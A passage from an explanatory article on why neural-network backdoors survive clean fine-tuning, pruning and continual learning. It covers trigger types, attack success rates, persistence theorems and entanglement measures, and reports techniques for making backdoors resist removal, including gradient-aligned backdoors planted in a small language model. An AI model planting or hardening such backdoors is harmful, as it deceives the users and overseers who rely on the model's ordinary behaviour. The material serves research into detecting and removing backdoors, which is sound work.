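# Why neural network backdoors resist unlearning and removal

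## What is a backdoor, and what counts as removing it?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a piece of code that lets an intruder into a system with a secret password. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares the two kinds of backdoor because in both, the system behaves normally on normal inputs and only someone who knows the secret can activate the hidden behaviour. In a neural network, that behaviour is stored among the millions of numerical weights that also do the model's ordinary work, so there is no separate line of code for an engineer to find and delete.

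Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the first demonstration in *BadNets* (2017). They built a classifier of US traffic signs that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, was on the sign. Its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%. They were worried about the supply chain. Training a large network took weeks on many graphics processors, so many users paid someone else to do it or downloaded a finished model. Such a user would normally check the model's accuracy on held-out examples and accept it if the score was high enough. A backdoored model passes that check because none of those examples contains the trigger.

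Ordinary testing can miss backdoors in older kinds of classifier as well as in neural networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoors in classifiers including random forests and linear support vector machines. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points, while the backdoors worked on at least 96.67% of triggered inputs across all the conditions tested.

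### A worked case

Much of the research on removal uses small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Suppose an attacker adds the same small patch of pixels to 5,000 of the training images, a poisoning rate of 10%, and relabels them as aeroplanes, the target class. A network trained on this data learns two tasks. The main task is to sort ordinary photographs into the ten classes, and the backdoor task is to classify any image with the patch as an aeroplane.

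*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of attack on ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers. At a 10% poisoning rate, the network classified 93.65% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the target label to 100% of the triggered ones. The same network trained without poison scored 93.76% on ordinary images, a difference of about 11 mistakes in 10,000, which no user would notice.

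Two measures describe such a model. Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to image x, y for the true label, t for the target label, and B(x) for the same image with the trigger added. Then, counting over the test set:

Clean accuracy = (images with f(x) = y) ÷ (all images)

Attack success rate (ASR) = (images with y ≠ t and f(B(x)) = t) ÷ (images with y ≠ t)

The second formula leaves out images that already belong to the target class. A model with no backdoor would correctly label most triggered aeroplanes as aeroplanes, and counting them would give it an ASR of about 10%. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the ASR in the worked case is calculated from the 9,000 images in the other classes.

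The accuracy figure of about 93% depends on the training recipe as well as on the backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences, reports 93.65% for a close relative of ResNet-18 trained on unpoisoned data. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) used the same benchmark and found that the patch-poisoned network started about 2 points below an unpoisoned control, which scored 93.71%. So the same attack lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point in one laboratory's set-up and by about 2 points in another's, before any defence was applied.

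A 10% poisoning rate is conventional in experiments, but attackers can succeed with much less. Zhang and colleagues also reached an ASR of 100% with the patch at a 1% poisoning rate. In Chen and colleagues' face recognition experiments, about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of about 600,000 were enough for an ASR above 90%.

These networks are small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use them as a test bed because training many copies takes little compute. Xu and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on networks of this size, using CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class dataset CIFAR-100.

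### Gradients, representations and forgetting

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and the activations that encode a given input are the network's representation of it. A photograph of a dog is nearly identical to the same photograph with the patch, but their representations must diverge somewhere inside a backdoored network, because the network labels the first a dog and the second an aeroplane.

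Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient. The main task's gradient is an average over ordinary images, and the backdoor task's gradient is an average over triggered images with the target label. The angle between these two gradients matters for removal because it affects whether a step that improves the main task also disturbs the backdoor.

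Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model from its existing weights, usually on a smaller dataset, instead of starting from random weights. Most people adapt downloaded models this way. Gu and colleagues say it takes a few hours on a single graphics processor, compared with weeks for full training. Fine-tuning on clean images is the most obvious thing to try against a backdoor.

Backdoor unlearning is meant to work through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an earlier skill abruptly while it learns a new one. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measure this forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the network's outputs on the old task's data. Most researchers who study catastrophic forgetting try to prevent it, but someone removing a backdoor wants the network to forget the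 backdoor task and nothing else.

### The main families of trigger

The simplest trigger is the patch in *BadNets*, a small fixed pattern that covers part of the image. Chen and colleagues introduced the blend trigger, which faintly mixes a pattern into the whole image by making each pixel a weighted average of the two. *Reflection Backdoor* (2020) used triggers that look like natural reflections, such as those a window pane leaves in a photograph. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) added faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, an attack that later papers call SIG. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bent the image with a small, smooth distortion instead of adding a pattern. *LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) replaced hand-made patterns with a trigger learned along with the model, a form of invisible noise. *Composite Backdoor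 Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) built its trigger entirely from a combination of ordinary features that the main task already uses.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of these triggers. The table below shows their results before any defence. The patch row comes from a different training run than the worked case above.

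| Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.76% | n/a |
| Patch (BadNets) | 93.50% | 100.00% |
| Blend | 93.51% | 100.00% |
| Reflection | 93.29% | 99.46% |
| Sinusoidal (SIG) | 93.27% | 99.74% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 92.05% | 99.23% |
| Learned noise (LIRA) | 93.62% | 100.00% |
| Composite | 92.47% | 94.43% |

The backdoors are similar by these two measures, though the composite trigger is somewhat weaker than the rest. But people can spot some triggers much more easily than others. When Nguyen and Tran asked human inspectors to tell triggered images from clean ones, the inspectors were wrong 28% of the time for warped images and less than 8% of the time for patch, blend, sinusoidal and reflection triggers.

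SIG differs from the patch in its labels as well as its pattern. Barni and colleagues put the stripes only on images that already belonged to the target class and left every label correct, so a person checking the dataset would find no mislabelled images. Because the network can recognise those images by their ordinary content, training gives it a weaker push to learn the trigger, and the attacker has to poison a larger share of the class. Barni and colleagues wanted the stripes to be sufficient for the network to predict the class, but not necessary. If every training example of the class carried stripes, the network might stop recognising the class without them.

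Two papers that both report a 10% poisoning rate may have run attacks of very different strength, because some papers count poisoned images as a share of the whole dataset and others as a share of the target class. One class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so poisoning 10% of the dataset with SIG would mean adding the striped trigger to every image in the target class. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), SIG reached an ASR of only 48.18% when a tenth of the target class carried the trigger, and the main experiments used half of the class.

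### What the defender has to work with

The defender has usually downloaded a model from a public repository and wants to make it safe before using it. They can inspect, delete or further train any of its weights. They also have a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples. In BackdoorBench, this set is 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues describe the clean set as too small to train a new model from scratch.

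The defender does not have the trigger or the poisoned data, and may not know the target class either. Zhu and colleagues designed one version of their method for a defender who knows the target class and another for one who does not. The defender also cannot measure the ASR, because calculating it requires triggered images. Researchers can calculate it only because they planted the backdoor themselves, and that knowledge sometimes influences the defence they are testing. Xu and colleagues point out that BackdoorBench sets the threshold of one pruning defence by its attack success on the test set, which no real defender would know.

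A defender who controls the training can look for poisoned images and discard them before training begins. Someone running a finished model can screen inputs and reject suspicious ones, which may block the attack but leaves the backdoor in the model. Strictly, removing a backdoor means changing the model itself so that it no longer has the backdoor behaviour.

### Three standards of removal

The most common standard is a low ASR with clean accuracy preserved. Zhang and colleagues count a repair as successful when the ASR falls with minimal loss of accuracy, and Xu and colleagues set the threshold at an ASR of 5%, or 450 of the 9,000 triggered images in the worked case. A threshold of zero would make little sense because any classifier mistakes a few images for members of the target class. The control models that Xu and colleagues accepted as clean scored between 0.6% and 4.5%.

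The standard requires both a low ASR and a high clean accuracy, because a network that labels every image "truck" has an ASR of zero but a clean accuracy of only 10%. A more realistic repair is fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the remaining network. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the worked case and got an ASR of 0.98% and a clean accuracy of 91.37%, a drop of a little over 2 points. By the usual standard, the backdoor has been removed.

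But a low ASR does not show that the model now classifies triggered images correctly. It may stop labelling a patched photograph of a dog as an aeroplane and label it as a cat instead. BackdoorBench therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their true label. The ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and the shortfall is the share of triggered images that get neither the target label nor the true one. Wu and colleagues found that this shortfall grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to a traffic-sign dataset (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). With more classes, there are more wrong labels the model can give besides the target.

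Under a stricter standard, a backdoor counts as removed only if it does not come back quickly. A repaired model can give the right answers while its weights still hold most of what the backdoor needs. The retuning test briefly trains the repaired model on a few triggered examples and compares it with a clean model trained the same way. Zhu and colleagues report that several leading defences fail this test, with the ASR climbing back above 80% in most cases. This matters because the buyer of a repaired model will often fine-tune it again, possibly on data from an untrusted source.

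The strictest standard requires the repaired model to give the same outputs as a model never trained on poisoned data, on both clean and triggered inputs. This is essentially what Zhu and colleagues call complete backdoor unlearning. If the never-poisoned model recognises a dog in a picture with the trigger patch, the repaired model must recognise it too, so labelling it a cat would fail the standard. The standard also allows errors that the backdoor didn't cause. For example, a strong blend trigger may obscure a picture so much that the never-poisoned model misclassifies it, and the repaired model may then make the same error.

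Matching outputs is the strictest test of behaviour, but it does not replace the retuning test. Two networks can give the same outputs for every image in a test set and still have different weights, and one of them could relearn the backdoor faster. An evaluator who wants to be confident would run both tests.

### Why retraining is the reference point

A model trained from scratch on clean data cannot contain the poison's influence, because the poison never affected its weights. It is therefore the natural standard for judging whether a method has removed that influence. Xu and colleagues note that researchers already judge removal this way in machine unlearning, the wider effort to make trained models lose particular data or abilities. In backdoor experiments, the equivalent is a never-poisoned twin, a control model trained by the same recipe without effective poison.

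The comparison needs some tolerance because clean accuracy varies between training runs, and two networks trained on identical clean data from different random starting points will classify some images differently. "The same outputs" therefore has to mean outputs as close as those of two clean models would be to each other.

Defenders often cannot remove a backdoor by retraining the model from scratch. The defender has only a few per cent of the training data, and a model trained on so little would perform much worse than the suspect one. Even with the full training set, the defender would first have to find the poisoned images, because training on them again would put the backdoor back. Training is also expensive, which is why the defender downloaded a finished model.

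## Why does a backdoor survive further training on clean data?

Training on clean images corrects a network only where it gets those images wrong, and it changes the weights only in directions that affect its outputs on them. It therefore barely corrects a backdoor that relies on other directions. Researchers have formalized this idea in theorems, and it explains much of what they observe. It does not explain why clean fine-tuning removes some backdoors and training on new tasks gradually removes others.

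### Networks learn the backdoor first

A network that trains on poisoned data usually learns the backdoor task well before the main task. Zhang and colleagues tracked both while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After 10 epochs, or passes through the training data, the ASR of the patch trigger was already 100%, while clean accuracy was only 71%. By epoch 100, clean accuracy had risen to 94% and the ASR was still 100%. The other 12 attacks they tested had ASRs of at least 93% at epoch 10, with clean accuracies between 68% and 82%.

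Networks also learned the backdoor first in other experiments. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the patch reached an ASR of 100% after 5 epochs, when accuracy was 87%. With VGG-13, another image network, the patch took 15 epochs to reach the same ASR on CIFAR-10, when accuracy was 74%. A patch is easy to learn because it looks the same in every poisoned image and always goes with the same label, whereas aeroplanes vary in shape, colour and background.

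The poisoned images stayed in the training data throughout these runs, so they would have restored the backdoor if it had started to fade. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they trained a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. Over those 100 epochs, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, so the network was still learning a lot, but the ASR stayed at 100%.

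### What one clean training step does to the backdoor

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Take a single score, such as the one for "aeroplane", and write it s(x, w) for an input x and weights w. In a real network this is a very complicated function of the weights. If the weights stay close to some starting point w₀, however, a straight-line approximation may be good enough:

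s(x, w) ≈ s(x, w₀) + g(x) · (w − w₀)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the score, not the loss, at the starting weights w₀. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. The formula is the neural tangent kernel approximation, which mathematicians developed for very wide networks, where each weight needs to move only a little during training. Zhang and colleagues apply it at the point where the network has finished learning the backdoor.

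Now suppose the network trains for one step on a clean image c whose correct score is y. The residual is r = y − s(c), the gap between the score the network should give and the one it gives now. If the loss is half the squared residual, gradient descent changes the weights by η × r × g(c), where η is the learning rate, a number that sets the size of each step. Putting this change into the approximation gives the effect on the score of a triggered image b:

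change in s(b) = η × r × [g(b) · g(c)]

The term in brackets is the overlap between the two images. It measures how far an adjustment made for the clean image carries over to the triggered one. (The neural tangent kernel is the function that gives this overlap for any pair of inputs.)

A backdoor therefore has two possible protections against clean training. The network can learn a lot from clean images without changing its response to the trigger if the overlap is close to zero. If the residual is close to zero, the network already fits the clean images, so the step is tiny however large the overlap is. A finished model with high clean accuracy may have both protections.

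### The persistence theorems

The simplest theorem covers the case where the total change in the weights during clean training is exactly orthogonal to g(b) for every triggered image b. The second term of the approximation is then zero, so every triggered image keeps exactly the score it had before.

Zhang and colleagues prove this for orthogonal gradient descent, a method that forces each update to be orthogonal to the gradients of earlier tasks. The proof takes one line because the result follows almost directly from the assumption. The case is also idealized, since the method is designed to preserve old skills and someone cleaning a model would have no reason to use it on the backdoor task.

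Their second theorem covers ordinary gradient descent. Suppose that clean training continues until the network fits every clean example exactly. Under the straight-line approximation, the total change in the triggered images' scores is

Δ = K_bc × K_cc⁻¹ × r

In this formula r lists the residuals on all the clean images when clean training begins. K_bc is a table of the overlaps between triggered and clean images, and K_cc is a table of the overlaps among the clean images themselves. The inverse of K_cc allows for clean images that resemble each other, so that the formula does not count the same correction twice. Replacing each part by its size gives an upper bound:

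average of Δ² ≤ (1/n_b) × ‖K_cc⁻¹‖² × ‖r‖² × ‖K_bc‖²

Here n_b is the number of triggered images, and the double bars denote the norm of a vector or matrix. The squared error on the backdoor task after clean training is at most twice its value before clean training, plus twice this average. The error before clean training is small because the network learned the backdoor quickly.

The residuals and the overlaps multiply each other in the bound. Halving all the residuals cuts the bound to a quarter, and halving all the overlaps as well cuts it to a sixteenth. In the two-stage experiment, the residuals were large when the poisoned images were removed, so a good fit to clean data could not have protected the backdoor. Low overlap is the more likely explanation.

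### An example with two weights

A linear model with two weights shows both protections. Its score is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. The gradient of this score with respect to the weights is the input, so the overlap between two inputs is their dot product.

Let the only clean input be (1, 0), with a target of 1, and let the weights be (1.2, 5). The model's score is 1.2, so the residual is −0.2, and training lowers the first weight to 1. The second weight stays at 5 because the second entry of the clean input is zero.

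A trigger of (0, 1) adds 5 to the score both before and after training, because its overlap with the clean input is zero. A trigger of (0.6, 0.8) has the same length but points partly in the clean direction. It adds 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.72 before training and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6 afterwards. The change of −0.12 is the residual of −0.2 times the overlap of 0.6. Even with this substantial overlap, the trigger loses only about 2.5% of its effect, because the model was already close to the clean target.

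Other starting weights separate the two factors further:

| Trigger | Weights before | Residual | Trigger's effect before | Trigger's effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1.2, 5) | −0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 5) | −0.2 | 4.72 | 4.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 5) | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 5) | 0.2 | 4.48 | 4.6 |

In the third row, the model already fits the clean input, so training on it changes nothing despite the overlap. In the last row, the clean score starts too low, so clean training strengthens the trigger. The upper bound doesn't distinguish this case from the second row, because squaring the residual removes its sign.

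Clean data could remove the backdoor only if it included an input with a non-zero second entry. For instance, adding a clean example (0, 1) with a target of 0 would reduce the second weight from 5 to 0. The trigger (0, 1) would then have no effect, and the trigger (0.6, 0.8) would add only 0.6.

### Directions that clean data do not use

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove an exact version of this for linear models. Their result applies when the poisoned example lies in a direction where every clean example is zero. Such a direction might come from unused pixels or from a table column with the same value in every row. The trained model splits into two independent parts, one for the clean data and one for the poison, so its predictions on clean inputs are identical to those of a model trained without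 the poison.

A defender who has only clean examples cannot use them to tell the two models apart, and errors on those examples produce no gradient in the unused direction. Weight decay, a penalty in many training recipes that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, still acts in that direction. In Peinemann and colleagues' setting, the poisoned example stays in the training data and offsets a similar penalty. If training continued on clean data alone, the penalty would gradually shrink the backdoor part towards zero.

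Weight decay can be slow to shrink weights that the clean data doesn't use. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, for example, plain gradient descent would need about 139,000 steps to halve such a weight. For a defender with 2,500 images in batches of 128, that is about 7,000 epochs.

Real datasets may have few completely unused directions, but they have many in which clean examples barely vary. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study these directions in linear classifiers trained on simulated two-class data. For squared loss, they prove that a trigger of a given strength works best in the direction where the clean data vary least, because the clean examples there provide little signal to counteract it. They saw the same pattern in ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, averaged over 25 runs. Their theory covers how easily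 a model learns a backdoor, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives later clean training. But the same lack of signal would also leave clean training with little to correct it.

Flynn and colleagues also point out that almost any two directions are close to orthogonal when the data have many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a random pattern of that size is typically within about one degree of perpendicular to the average difference between two classes. So a trigger can have little in common with the main task even if nobody designed it that way. However, this applies to input patterns. In a deep network, the overlap that matters is between gradients, and it can be much larger.

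The separation that protects a backdoor in the original network can also stop it from spreading to a new one. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tested this with distillation, in which a new "student" network learns to copy the outputs of an existing "teacher". The backdoored teachers had nearly perfect ASRs, but for conventional triggers, the ASR of students trained on clean images fell almost to zero. Clean images rarely activated the representations that the trigger relied on, so the teachers' outputs gave the students little information about the backdoor. In the two-weight example, a student that starts at (0, 0) and copies the teacher's score on (1, 0) ends at (1, 0), so its second weight never becomes 5. Fine-tuning differs because it starts from the teacher's weights, which already include the 5.

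The same paper also tested a backdoor built on features that ordinary images do use, and the students inherited that one.

### How far the theory reaches

The straight-line approximation is reliable only when the weights move a short distance. In the two-stage experiment, clean training raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, which probably took large changes in the weights. As the weights move, the gradients g(x) change too, so two images with little overlap at the start may have more later. The theorems also assume squared loss, whereas image classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, which is based on the probability the network gives to the correct label.

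Zhang and colleagues' derivation also has a technical problem. It assumes that the matrix of clean gradients can be inverted, which requires exactly as many clean examples as weights, but the approximation is meant for networks with far more weights than examples. This problem can be fixed, because the bound above also follows from the solution gradient descent reaches in such a network, provided that K_cc has an inverse.

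A more serious weakness is that the bound may be too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues treat the factor ‖K_cc⁻¹‖² as a constant, but it becomes very large if the training set contains near-duplicate images, because their gradients are almost the same. The bound would then allow a large change in the backdoor even if the overlap were small. Following earlier work, they also count two gradients as orthogonal when the angle between them is about 70 degrees. The cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34, so about a third of each clean step would still lie along the backdoor gradient.

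The target class's score on a triggered image can also fall a long way without lowering the ASR, as long as it remains the highest. A backdoor with a wide margin can therefore keep an ASR of 100% while clean training weakens it.

An upper bound can show that a backdoor is safe from clean training, but not that it will disappear. It therefore doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' inference that clean training weakens a backdoor that overlaps heavily with the main task, and the last row of the table above is a counterexample. Their own tests of defences also fit poorly with the idea that orthogonal backdoors are the hardest to remove. The defences mostly succeeded against nearly orthogonal triggers and did badly against the composite trigger, which overlaps most with the main task. The theorems are about plain clean training and don't cover how defences such as pruning act on the network.

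### When fine-tuning does remove the backdoor

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, found that plain fine-tuning on clean data could remove ordinary backdoors if the learning rate was high enough. They held back 5% of the training data for the defender and fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-18 models on it for 50 epochs. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after fine-tuning.

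| Dataset and trigger | Before | Learning rate 0.005 | Learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 99.64% | 14.08% | 1.79% |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 100.00% | 58.30% | 8.48% |
| Traffic signs, patch | 99.99% | 93.31% | 3.09% |
| Traffic signs, blend | 99.97% | 52.74% | 1.86% |

For the patch on CIFAR-10, the higher rate also lowered clean accuracy from 91.54% to 88.68%. On the traffic signs, accuracy rose slightly. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the same treatment cut accuracy from 89.65% to 51.38%.

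The theorems do not predict such a strong effect of the learning rate. In the linearised model, the learning rate changes how quickly training reaches its end point but not the end point itself, as long as the steps are small enough for training to be stable. Some of the models trained at the lower rate may simply not have finished training after 50 epochs. But speed alone can hardly explain the result for the traffic-sign patch, where doubling the rate reduced the ASR from 93% to 3%. The larger steps probably moved the weights outside the region where the linear approximation holds.

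The residuals were also nonzero, because the defender's images were new to the network. A model with a clean accuracy of 91.54% would misclassify roughly 210 of 2,500 such images, and each mistake produces a sizeable gradient.

Pham and colleagues explain the result using a loss landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height of the ground there. The main task and the backdoor task have different landscapes, so the same weights can have a low loss on one and a high loss on the other. The researchers measured models along a straight line from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned weights. Clean loss and accuracy hardly changed, but the loss on triggered images rose gradually and the ASR fell to nearly zero. The backdoored and repaired models were thus connected by a path of models that all did the main task about equally well, so maintaining clean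 accuracy did not require keeping the backdoor.

### Why flat regions are harder to leave

How easily fine-tuning escapes the backdoored region depends partly on the shape of the backdoor landscape. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so the rise in loss after a small move depends on the curvature. Pham and colleagues approximate it as

rise in backdoor loss ≤ ½ × λ × d²

where d is the distance the weights move and λ is the sharpest curvature in any direction. Suppose the backdoor loss starts near zero and the weights move a distance of 0.5. With a curvature of 40, the loss could rise by as much as 5, which in cross-entropy terms means that the network gives the target label a probability below 1%. With a curvature of 0.4, the loss could rise by at most 0.05, and the probability would still be about 95%. The same movement that destroys a backdoor in a narrow valley can leave one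 in a flat valley almost intact.

How far fine-tuning moves the weights also matters. Pham and colleagues trained backdoored models to reach flat regions of the loss and to withstand clean fine-tuning. Early in fine-tuning, the gradients on clean data were much smaller in these models than in ordinary backdoored models, so the weights tended to move less, and the movement that did occur weakened the backdoor less. On CIFAR-10, the patch trigger kept an ASR of 100% at both learning rates.

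Flatness was only part of the reason. Adding flatness-seeking to ordinary backdoor training, with nothing else changed, raised the ASR after fine-tuning from 14.08% to 28.6% at the lower rate and from 1.79% to 3.14% at the higher rate. Against a different defence, which also seeks flat regions during fine-tuning, the same change raised the ASR from 2.5% to 99.99%. How much flatness matters therefore depends heavily on the defence. The curvature argument also assumes, based on how the models were trained, that λ is close to zero, so it is better as an explanation than as a prediction.

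### Fading as a model learns new tasks

In the 2024 experiments by Zhang and by Pham, the later training used clean data for the same task. Many deployed models instead go on to learn new tasks, which is called continual learning. Continual learning removes one of the backdoor's two protections, because a network has large residuals on classes it has never seen.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and planted the backdoor during the first. A clean-label attack, which leaves the training labels correct, stopped working at the second task. A patch trigger stopped working at the third, and a dynamic trigger, which varies from image to image, at the fourth. In one example, the network at first labelled a picture of a dog containing the trigger as a cat. Heat maps showed that the part of the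 image that most affected the network's answer shifted from the trigger to the dog's face.

On average, the backdoors faded gradually. The three attacks had average success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks under a continual-learning method that uses the network's earlier predictions as extra training targets.

Guo and colleagues attribute the fading to drift in the weights, which they found was uneven. They compared the 200 neurons that mattered most to the first task with 200 random ones over the next four tasks. The weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random neurons by 0.36. Different tasks used mostly different neurons, with at most 6.4% overlap between any two tasks. A backdoor lasted through all five tasks when the researchers placed it in the stable neurons, but its loss rose sharply from the second task onwards when they placed it in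 random ones.

Continual-learning methods try to preserve a network's old skills, and they also protect a backdoor that shares neurons with one of those skills. Neurons that the main task doesn't need can change when the network learns something new, so keeping a backdoor separate from the main task doesn't always help it survive.

Clean data that preserves a language model's original skill can also preserve its backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor trained so that its gradients align with those of the clean task. The researchers planted it in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, while training the model to judge whether film reviews are positive. Further training on other tasks lowered accuracy on the reviews to 81% and the attack success rate to 67%. When the researchers mixed clean film reviews into that further training,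 accuracy was 87.79% and the attack success rate was 100%. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) compares this study with other recent work and concludes that the way attackers train a backdoor can affect how well it survives later training.

*BadGCL* (2026) gives a theorem for this kind of persistence in graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and links. If the clean and backdoor gradients are aligned, the backdoor loss stays below a limit after later harmless updates. The limit depends on how much the continual-learning system lets performance on the old clean tasks deteriorate. A system that forgets less of its clean tasks will therefore also tend to keep the backdoor.

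Both low and high overlap can protect a backdoor because the effect of overlap depends on its direction. When the two tasks' loss gradients are at right angles, a small step that improves one task leaves the other unchanged. At more than 90 degrees, the step makes the other task worse, so clean training erodes the backdoor. At less than 90 degrees, the step improves both tasks. Zhang and colleagues found angles below 90 degrees in every measurement of the two tasks' average gradients, so a small enough clean step would, if anything, have slightly strengthened those backdoors. But they measured batches of 1,024 images at two points in training, so their results don't establish what happens over thousands of steps at a high learning rate, the setting in which Pham and colleagues saw backdoors disappear.

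## How does a trigger become entangled with the main task?

A backdoor can overlap with the main task in the data, the network's representations or its weights. Researchers call all three "entanglement", but a backdoor can have a lot of one kind and little of another. The composite trigger, for example, produces images that almost never occur in ordinary data, yet the network learns them with weight changes much like those for the main task.

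### Overlap in the data

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, treat a task as a probability distribution over pairs of images and labels. The main task's distribution contains ordinary images with their true labels. The backdoor distribution contains those too, plus triggered images with the target label. The backdoor distance is the extra probability that the backdoor distribution gives to triggered images and their labels:

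backdoor distance = sum of max(P_backdoor(x, y) − P_main(x, y), 0) over all triggered images x and labels y

It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

Suppose a backdoor affects one class, which makes up a tenth of all images, and the attacker adds one triggered image for every ten images in that class. Triggered images then make up about 1% of the backdoor distribution. If they never occur in ordinary data, the distance is about 0.0099. To compare attacks, Tang and colleagues divide this distance by the class's share of all images and by the poisoning ratio, both 0.1 here, which gives a normalised distance of about 0.99.

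The distance falls if triggered images resemble ordinary data, or if the backdoored model's outputs for them stay close to a clean model's. Most attacks meet neither condition. Tang and colleagues estimated that an image with a patch is about 400 times less likely to occur naturally than the same image without one. For a composite image, which mixes two pictures into one, the figure was about 60 million. These figures are rough because they rely on an image generator to estimate the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the normalised distance was 0.98 for the patch and 1.00 for the composite trigger. An attack that Tang and colleagues designed to reduce the distance lowered it to 0.37.

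They also found that the distance predicts how easily a defender can detect a backdoor. They ran six detectors on 4,800 backdoored and 800 clean models, took the best detector's accuracy for each attack and dataset, and rescaled it so that guessing scored 0. The correlation with backdoor distance was 0.98. Sixteen of the 24 distances lay between 0.92 and 1.00, so this correlation depends mostly on two unusual attacks. But the correlation was also 0.98 when they varied the distance of their own attack in nine steps.

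These results are about finding a backdoored model, not repairing it.

### Overlap in representations

The backdoor and the main task overlap in their representations when they rely on the same neurons. One measure of a neuron's part in the backdoor is its trigger-activated change, the difference between its activations on triggered and clean images. If the main task also needs a neuron with a large change, deleting that neuron to weaken the backdoor harms the main task too. Defenders cannot calculate this change directly because they have no triggered images. According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), methods that use only clean data still have limited success in finding the neurons with large changes.

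*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports an example of this entanglement in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The attack left all training labels correct. Pruning the neurons that fired least on clean inputs, until accuracy had dropped by 4 percentage points, did not change the attack success rate in three of the test conditions. The largest drop in the other conditions was 28 points, with an uncertainty almost as large. The paper's explanation is that the network had learned the trigger in neurons that also process clean inputs, so there were no dormant backdoor neurons to delete.

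Two tasks can share a neuron without sharing any weights. In the earlier two-weight model, the clean input (1, 0) and the trigger (0, 1) use different weights, but both signals pass through the same neuron, so deleting it removes both. A backdoor can therefore survive fine-tuning because its weights are separate from the main task's, and it can be hard to prune because removing the shared neuron also damages the main task.

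Zhang and colleagues also use a linearity score, which measures how closely the backdoor's part of the network resembles a linear function. They take the 3% of neurons that contribute most on triggered images, add random noise to the inputs of this sub-network and fit a straight line between the changes in its inputs and outputs. The score is R², the share of the variation that the line explains. Strong triggers tend to score close to 1 because they produce large activations. Most of these networks replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, so a sub-network with large positive activations behaves like a linear function. A high score suggests that the backdoor is a simple shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the main task uses the same neurons.

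### Overlap in the weights

The orthogonality angle compares how the two tasks would change the weights. Zhang and colleagues take 1,024 clean and 1,024 triggered images, average the loss gradient over each batch and calculate the angle between the averages. With G_m for the main task's average gradient and G_b for the backdoor task's, this is

angle = arccos[(G_m · G_b) ÷ (‖G_m‖ × ‖G_b‖)]

The table shows their 2024 results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

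| Trigger | Angle at epoch 10 | Angle at epoch 100 | Linearity at epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 72.4° | 78.8° | 0.99 |
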